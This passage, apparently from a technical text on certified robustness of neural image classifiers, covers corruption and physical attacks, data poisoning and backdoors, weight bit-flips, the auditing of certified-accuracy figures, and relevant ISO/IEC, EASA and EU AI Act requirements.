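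How a model was trained can matter more than its certificate for inputs the certificate does not cover. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compares seven ways of training a base classifier on MNIST, all smoothed with σ = 0.25. The smoothed classifier got 98.1% of brightened digits right with the best training method, 91.6% with plain training on noisy images and 63.1% with the worst method. The same smoothing theorem applies to all seven, so it can't explain the 35-point gap.

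On CIFAR-10-C, *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that smoothed classifiers did much worse on low-frequency corruptions, which change broad areas of the image gradually. Gaussian noise hides fine detail, so a network trained on noisy images probably relies more on broad patterns of light and dark. Both fog and the Shadow Attack alter these patterns.

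Mixtures of changes are harder still. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, checked networks against blur and pixel noise together. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, and the table of weights is called a kernel. For a fixed image, the blurred version depends linearly on the kernel, so Duong and colleagues put one extra linear layer in front of the network, with the kernel's entries and the pixel noise as its inputs. An ordinary verifier such as α,β-CROWN can then bound the output of the extended network.

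With pixel changes of up to 0.01 and no blur, the verifier found counterexamples in none of the tested cases on a CIFAR-100 network and in 20% of those on a TinyImageNet network. Also letting each entry of the blur kernel vary by up to 0.1 raised these shares to 85% and 70%. On CIFAR-10 networks trained to be robust, the share rose only from 5% to 15%. The kernel's entries vary separately and need not add up to 1, so the allowed changes include brightening and others that camera shake would not produce. Duong and colleagues therefore counted only counterexamples that a standard measure of visual similarity rated as close to the original.

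The same method can also prove robustness to horizontal motion blur combined with noise on every pixel. For this combination, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 50 of 300 cases, refuted it in 206 and left 44 undecided.

Other certificates cover corruptions by describing them with a few parameters. *GSmooth* (2022) extends randomized smoothing to transformations such as zoom blur. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generative model on pairs of clean and corrupted images, then certifies a ball in the space of that model's inputs. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 3.9 captured most examples of defocus blur and JPEG compression. Covering three quarters of all the corrupted images required a radius of 10.2, at which no image could be certified. The proof also covers only corruptions that the generative model can reproduce.

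Some attackers alter the physical scene rather than the image file. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists patterned glasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and stickers that make a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit. Norm-ball certificates do not cover such stickers, but a patch certificate can cover one if the sticker stays within the assumed size in the image. That size depends on how close the camera is. If an attacker alters the file before the system resizes or rescales it, the certified radius has to be converted before it applies, as described earlier.

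### Poisoned training data

*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which target its training. Every attack described so far is an evasion attack.

An attacker might add photographs of stop signs to a training set, each with a small yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit". A network trained on this set may learn to classify stop signs with the square as speed limit signs, which makes the square a hidden trigger, or backdoor. A norm-ball certificate for a photograph of a clean stop sign can still be valid for this network, but it guarantees that the trigger won't change the prediction for that photograph only if adding the square is a small enough change to fit inside the ball.

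A certificate against poisoning must instead cover all the training sets that the attacker could have produced. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by dividing the training data into separate parts and training one model on each. A hash function assigns each image to a part based only on the image's content, so adding an image does not move any of the others. The models then vote on each test input.

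One inserted image can affect only one model, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. If 31 of 50 models vote for "ship" and 12 for "truck", nine inserted images can at worst leave "ship" ahead by 22 to 21, so the prediction does not change. Altering an existing training image amounts to deleting one and inserting another, which can affect two models, so the same prediction is guaranteed against only four altered images.

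The method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. When the CIFAR-10 training set is split into 50 parts, each model learns from just 1,000 images, which greatly reduces accuracy. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has altered the test input. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) addresses both altered training data and altered test inputs.

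A buyer of a finished network has no control over its training and can only search it for a backdoor. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that this search is a harder kind of problem than certifying robustness. A single perturbation of one input can refute robustness, but showing that a backdoor exists requires finding a trigger and establishing that it works on every input in a region. If the trigger's values come from a fixed list, no method can settle the question with a reasonable number of ordinary robustness checks, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

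Wurm's result concerns the worst case, so some networks may still be easy to check. Long Pham and Jun Sun's procedure combines sampling with bounds to certify that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate. But Shafi Goldwasser and co-workers showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

### Altered weights

An attacker with access to the computer's memory can change the network after it has been certified. Many deployed networks are quantized, meaning they store each weight as a small whole number, often in eight bits. In the usual format, the highest bit stands for −128. If the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) is stored this way, flipping that bit in the second weight turns 4 into −124. The score at (1, 1) then falls from 7 to −121, although the input hasn't changed. The certified radius of 1.4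 no longer applies because it was computed for the original weights.

In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes a model's weights by flipping bits in the memory that stores them. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) concerns attackers who don't know the weights. Radiation and imprecise analog chips can also change weights without an attacker.

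A certificate can allow for small errors in the weights. If each weight of the linear classifier may be off by up to η, the score at (1, 1) drops by at most 2η, so the prediction stays the same as long as η is below 3.5. Such a certificate doesn't cover a bit flip that changes a weight by 128, because the change is far larger than the certified bound.

Uncertain weights make verification fundamentally harder for networks with several layers, because the verifier has to multiply unknowns by each other rather than by known weights. Wurm shows this for networks with no nonlinear functions, which linear programming can verify quickly when the weights are fixed. If each weight can vary within even a very narrow range, deciding whether such a network can reach a forbidden output becomes as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. That problem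 is at least as hard as 3-SAT and may be harder.

Sound but incomplete methods remain possible. *NNV3* (2026) presents a new version of the verifier NNV that, according to Ladner and colleagues, also handles perturbed weights. An operator can guard against deliberate tampering by comparing a checksum of the weights in memory with that of the certified file, and repeating the comparison while the system runs.

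### Are norm-ball certificates worth having?

Because attackers can get around norm-ball certificates in so many ways, the certificates can seem like exact answers to a toy problem. Mangal and colleagues describe two versions of this objection. One is that the assumed attacker is too weak, because real attackers have no reason to stay inside a ball. The other is that the assumed attacker is too strong, because few real attackers can adjust every pixel separately. They also acknowledge that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and rarely use certified defences.

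They nevertheless defend this research. A classifier that changes its answer because of an invisible alteration has a fault, so robustness in a small ball is a minimum requirement. The methods also carry over to other sets. A certificate for rotation, for example, can use a ball of angles. A more natural definition of similarity would probably rely on a second model to measure it, and an attacker could fool both models at once. A certificate on the received image also protects against an attacker who is limited to the ball.

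Cullen and colleagues do not dispute that last point, but they object to how people will use certificates. A company that believes its model has "guaranteed" robustness may neglect its other security measures, and they think this is likely enough to outweigh the benefit. They offer no study of how users behave, so this part of the argument is a prediction.

Certificates for different attacks can logically be combined. If the same classifier has a valid certificate for set A and another for set B around the same input, its prediction is constant across both sets.

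A classifier that is robust to two sets of changes can also be robust to changes outside both. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021) studies classifiers that are robust to ℓ1 changes of up to 12 and ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For a linear classifier with score s, the first condition limits the largest absolute weight to s/12, and the second limits the sum of the absolute weights to s/(8/255). The squared length of the weight vector is at most the product of these limits, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is at least √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61.

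For an arbitrary classifier, the same two certificates guarantee an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.22, because a slightly longer perturbation can lie outside both balls. The paper considers the larger figure plausible for ReLU networks, but this does not prove it.

Each added set also lowers the certified accuracy. If a model is correct and certified on 60% of images for one set and 50% for another, the share certified for both can be from 10% to 50%. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) analyses this overlap for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes and proposes training methods that increase it.

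Certificates can be hard to combine because many apply only to a classifier with a particular defence built in. Gaussian smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies of the input, and PatchCleanser certifies the result of a masking procedure. These are different classifiers, so a certificate for one does not cover the other's predictions, and a system that uses both defences needs a new proof.

An attacker can also combine two changes. If brightening and pixel noise can each reduce a margin of 1.0 by at most 0.7, the prediction is safe against either one alone. Applied together, they could reduce the margin by 1.4 and flip the prediction. The combined change belongs to neither certified set, so the two certificates do not rule it out. Duong and colleagues exploited this with blur and noise, and they needed a verifier that treats the combination as its own set.

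A norm-ball certificate permanently rules out one class of attack on one fixed model. Verifiers can extend the same methods to larger sets of perturbations, but certified accuracy falls. The guarantee is valuable where something outside the model limits how much the input can change, such as the known error of a sensor. Current ImageNet certificates offer little security where an attacker can submit any image, because invisible perturbations just outside the ball can still fool the classifier.

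### What would cover each attack

| What the attacker does | Does a norm-ball certificate cover it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a small change within the certified radius | Yes | Already covered |
| Makes a slightly larger change, perhaps guided by certificates | No | A larger radius, up to the point where the true class can change |
| Makes a change that is small in a different norm | Only if it also lies inside the certified ball | A certificate for that norm or for the union of both balls |
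| Shifts the brightness of the whole image evenly | Only if the shift is very small | Smoothing over brightness |
| Adds a smooth pattern of light and dark, as in the Shadow Attack | No | A certificate for a set that includes such patterns, which none of those described here does in general |
| Combines blur with pixel noise | No | A certificate for the mixture, as in the work of Duong and colleagues |
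| Rotates, zooms or compresses the image | Rarely | Certificates based on the transformation's parameters or on a learned set |
| Puts a sticker on an object | No | A patch certificate, if the sticker stays within the assumed size |
| Alters the file before preprocessing | Only after converting the radius | A certificate for the whole pipeline |
| Submits an unaltered photograph that the model gets wrong | No | Only a more accurate model |
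| Poisons the training data | No | Deep Partition Aggregation, up to a stated number of images |
| Uses a planted trigger | Only if the trigger fits inside the ball | A proof that no trigger of a given shape works |
| Changes the stored weights | No | A certificate for small weight errors, and checksums against tampering |

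## Reporting and auditing a certified accuracy figure

A buyer who hears only that a model has "49% certified accuracy" does not know which attacks the proofs cover or how many inputs the percentage is based on. The table lists what should be reported with such a number. The last column gives these details for a well-known example, the 49% that Cohen and colleagues published for ImageNet in 2019.

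| What to state | Why it matters | The 49% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set and radius | The proofs cover nothing else | ℓ2 changes shorter than 0.5 |
| Input scaling | A length of 0.5 is a 255 times larger change on a 0–1 scale than on a 0–255 scale | Pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Test data | A small sample gives an uncertain percentage | 500 ImageNet photographs |
| Clean accuracy | It shows how much accuracy the model gave up | 67% |
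| Abstentions | Leaving them out of the total raises the percentage | Counted as failures |
| Model and method | The proof may cover a modified model | ResNet-50, smoothed with σ = 0.25 |
| Confidence level | Sampling can produce false certificates | At most a 0.1% chance per image |
| Time limit | A longer run may certify more inputs | 100,000 noisy copies, 110 seconds per image |
| Accuracy under attack | It gives the upper bound | Not reported at this radius |

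ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on the use of formal proofs, requires part of this list. Anyone who applies its criterion for stable outputs must define at least the inputs, the outputs and the property that should hold.

### How far to trust the 49%

A certified accuracy of 49% on 500 photographs means that about 245 predictions were both correct and certified. Each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate, so the expected number of false certificates across all 500 is at most 0.5, but the chance of at least one could be as high as 39%.

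Cohen and colleagues therefore call the figure "approximate" certified accuracy and derive a correction. Let c be the reported share, m the number of images, α the error probability per image and ρ the chance that the correction itself fails. The true certified accuracy on those images is then at least

(c − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

With c = 0.49, m = 500 and both α and ρ at 0.001, this gives 48.0%. Allowing for false certificates therefore lowers the figure by about one percentage point.

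A user who needs all 500 certificates to be true can divide α by 500. The chance of even one false certificate is then at most 0.1%. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.25, this reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.91.

The choice of photographs matters more. If the 500 are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51/500), or 2.2 points, so the 95% interval for ImageNet as a whole runs from about 45% to 53%. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would cut the standard error to 0.2 points, but at 110 seconds each it would take 64 days on one graphics processor.

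The clean accuracy of 67% includes only photographs for which the program can confirm that the right class has a probability above one half. When Cohen and colleagues required only a clear lead over the runner-up, and used 10,000 copies, the smoothed classifier was right on 69% of photographs, wrong on 30% and abstained on 1%.

The attacks on the smoothed classifier used distances based on each photograph's own certified radius, so they test how tight the radii are but don't measure empirical robust accuracy at 0.5. Clean accuracy is therefore the only upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, which could be anywhere from about 48% to 70%.

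The audit shows with 99.9% confidence that the smoothed classifier gives the right class on at least 48.0% of those 500 photographs, whatever change shorter than 0.5 an attacker makes. This result does not cover the ResNet-50 without smoothing, and some of the other 51% may be robust too.

### From the test set to use

ISO/IEC notes that a guarantee around one test sample does not extend to other samples. For new photographs, certified accuracy is only an estimate of how often the program will make a correct prediction and certify it. The estimate holds if the new photographs resemble the test set. Suppose certified accuracy is 60% on daytime pictures and 20% on night pictures. A test set with 90% daytime pictures gives a certified accuracy of 56%, but the figure for a camera that takes half its pictures at night is 40%.

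A deployed system also needs a rule for inputs without a certificate of the required radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard rule, which is to abstain. Their ImageNet results for smoothing with σ = 0.5 show how this rule would work on 10,000 unaltered photographs if a person handled every one on which the system abstained.

| Required ℓ2 radius | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Rejected |
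|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 5,608 | 1,398 | 2,994 |
| 0.25 | 5,361 | 1,130 | 3,509 |
| 0.50 | 4,762 | 703 | 4,535 |
| 0.75 | 4,112 | 442 | 5,446 |

At 30 seconds per photograph, the rejections take 25 hours of work at the smallest radius and 45 at the largest. Certified accuracy alone does not show this workload, because it groups rejected photographs with those the system accepts but misclassifies.

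An attacker can increase the number of rejections. Suppose the attacker can change a photograph by up to 0.25, and the system rejects any photograph with a radius below 0.25. The smoothing radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), changes by at most the size of the attacker's change. A photograph that starts with a radius of 0.5 therefore keeps at least 0.25, and the system still accepts it, apart from sampling error. One that starts with 0.3 may drop to 0.05 and be rejected.

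In the table, the system accepts 6,491 unaltered photographs at a required radius of 0.25, but only 5,465 of them have a radius of at least 0.5. The attacker may be able to force the other 1,026 into rejection. The share the system is sure to accept and classify correctly under this attack is therefore 47.62%, the certified accuracy at 0.5, rather than the 53.61% at 0.25.

Accepted predictions are still protected against such changes, but an attacker can move a photograph that the model already gets wrong deeper into the wrong class until its prediction is accepted. If rejected inputs go to an ordinary network instead of a person, the attacker can also force a rejection and then only has to fool that network.

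### Comparisons that mislead

For a fair comparison, ISO/IEC requires that the networks perform the same task and that the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective. Two certified accuracies do not meet these requirements if they use different norms, or if they use the same radius but different input scaling. Cohen and colleagues rescaled their data in some comparisons to match earlier methods, and they warn that the CIFAR-10 radii in those comparisons are not comparable with those in the rest of their paper.

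A row of results can also come from several models. Cohen and colleagues' summary table gives the best noise level for each radius, so no single model achieves all its figures:

| Model | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| Best at each radius | | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

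The model with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has 0% at radius 1.0. The detailed results also confirm that the doubtful 19% at radius 2.0 belongs to the model with σ = 1.00. The bottom row takes the best of three models at each radius, but a buyer has to choose one noise level before any attack happens, so the row doesn't describe a model that anyone could deploy. Choosing the best model on the test images also slightly inflates the reported accuracy.

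Small differences between models may be due to chance. Suppose two models have certified accuracies of 49% and 51% on the same 500 photographs, with 15 photographs passing only for the first model and 25 only for the second. The difference is 10 photographs, with a standard error of about √40, or 6.3, so it is weak evidence that the second model is better.

A tool's success rate on a verification benchmark can differ from certified accuracy because the benchmark may leave out some test images. The vision transformer benchmark in the 2026 verification competition leaves out images on which an attack succeeded and, as Ladner and colleagues report, those that a simple method could easily prove robust. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the remaining 200, or 61.5%. Suppose those 200 came from 1,000 test images, of which the simple method proved 100 robust and the other 700 were misclassified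 or successfully attacked. Certified accuracy would be 22.3%. With 400 easy proofs and 400 failures, it would be 52.3%. The competition's ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Kaulen and colleagues report that the tools in fifth and sixth place in 2025 would have swapped places under an alternative scheme.

Many papers list smoothing next to deterministic methods, and the small chance of error in smoothing certificates has little effect on the comparison. On 10,000 images, the correction above lowers a certified accuracy of 50% by about 0.2 points. A difference in network size can matter more. Cohen and colleagues used a larger network than the methods they compared against in several comparisons, but when they smoothed the same small network that the strongest of those methods had used, smoothing still had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii.

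Reports should separate guarantees that hold only on average from guarantees for each input. For example, the two-stage version of ProxC certified slightly more images than ordinary smoothing, but only with the weaker, average guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues' table lists the type of guarantee in a separate column, which other papers could usefully copy.

### What standards and regulators ask for

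The ISO/IEC standard, published in August 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for neural networks. Under it, verification can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Its stability criterion must hold throughout a stated domain, not just on examples such as a validation set. Certificates for test images meet that condition only inside each image's perturbation set.

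A draft third part of the same ISO/IEC series defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations", which is close to the definition of a certificate. Another ISO/IEC draft, on verifying and validating AI systems, includes formal methods as a way to demonstrate robustness.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried formal methods on an industrial network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises an April 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. According to the summary, formal methods can help show that a model meets some of EASA's certification objectives, but the tools need to scale better. The report recommends no particular tool. In a presentation on the project, Cofer (2023) calls formal methods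 an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is weaker than an accepted one.

Collins Aerospace also supplied three networks for estimating remaining life to the verification competition. These networks return a number instead of a class, so the properties limit how the estimate may change. Ladner and colleagues describe robustness properties in which 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Other properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when inputs shift, or to stay in an expected range. Because each input has a physical meaning, these properties are closer to an engineer's requirements than a ball of small changes around a photograph.

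The ForMuLA results went into a larger research project called MLEAP. According to EASA, the project's three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for maintenance, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for drones. EASA expects the final report to support its rulemaking on AI.

The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in phases. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness and, where appropriate, to include measures against adversarial examples. It does not set a radius or require a proof. In November 2025, the aviation regulator EASA published for comment a proposal for detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for such systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026. In June 2026, EASA also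 opened a ten-week consultation on a new issue of its guidance, which adds more types of AI and higher levels of automation.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still describes both documents as proposals. The paper lists robustness testing among the evidence an applicant should provide, and suggests that authorities ask how the applicant verified robustness. It specifies no perturbation set, radius or minimum certified accuracy, so an applicant who offers a certificate has to justify those choices for their system. Neither this paper nor the ForMuLA summary reports an approval that relied on a robustness certificate.
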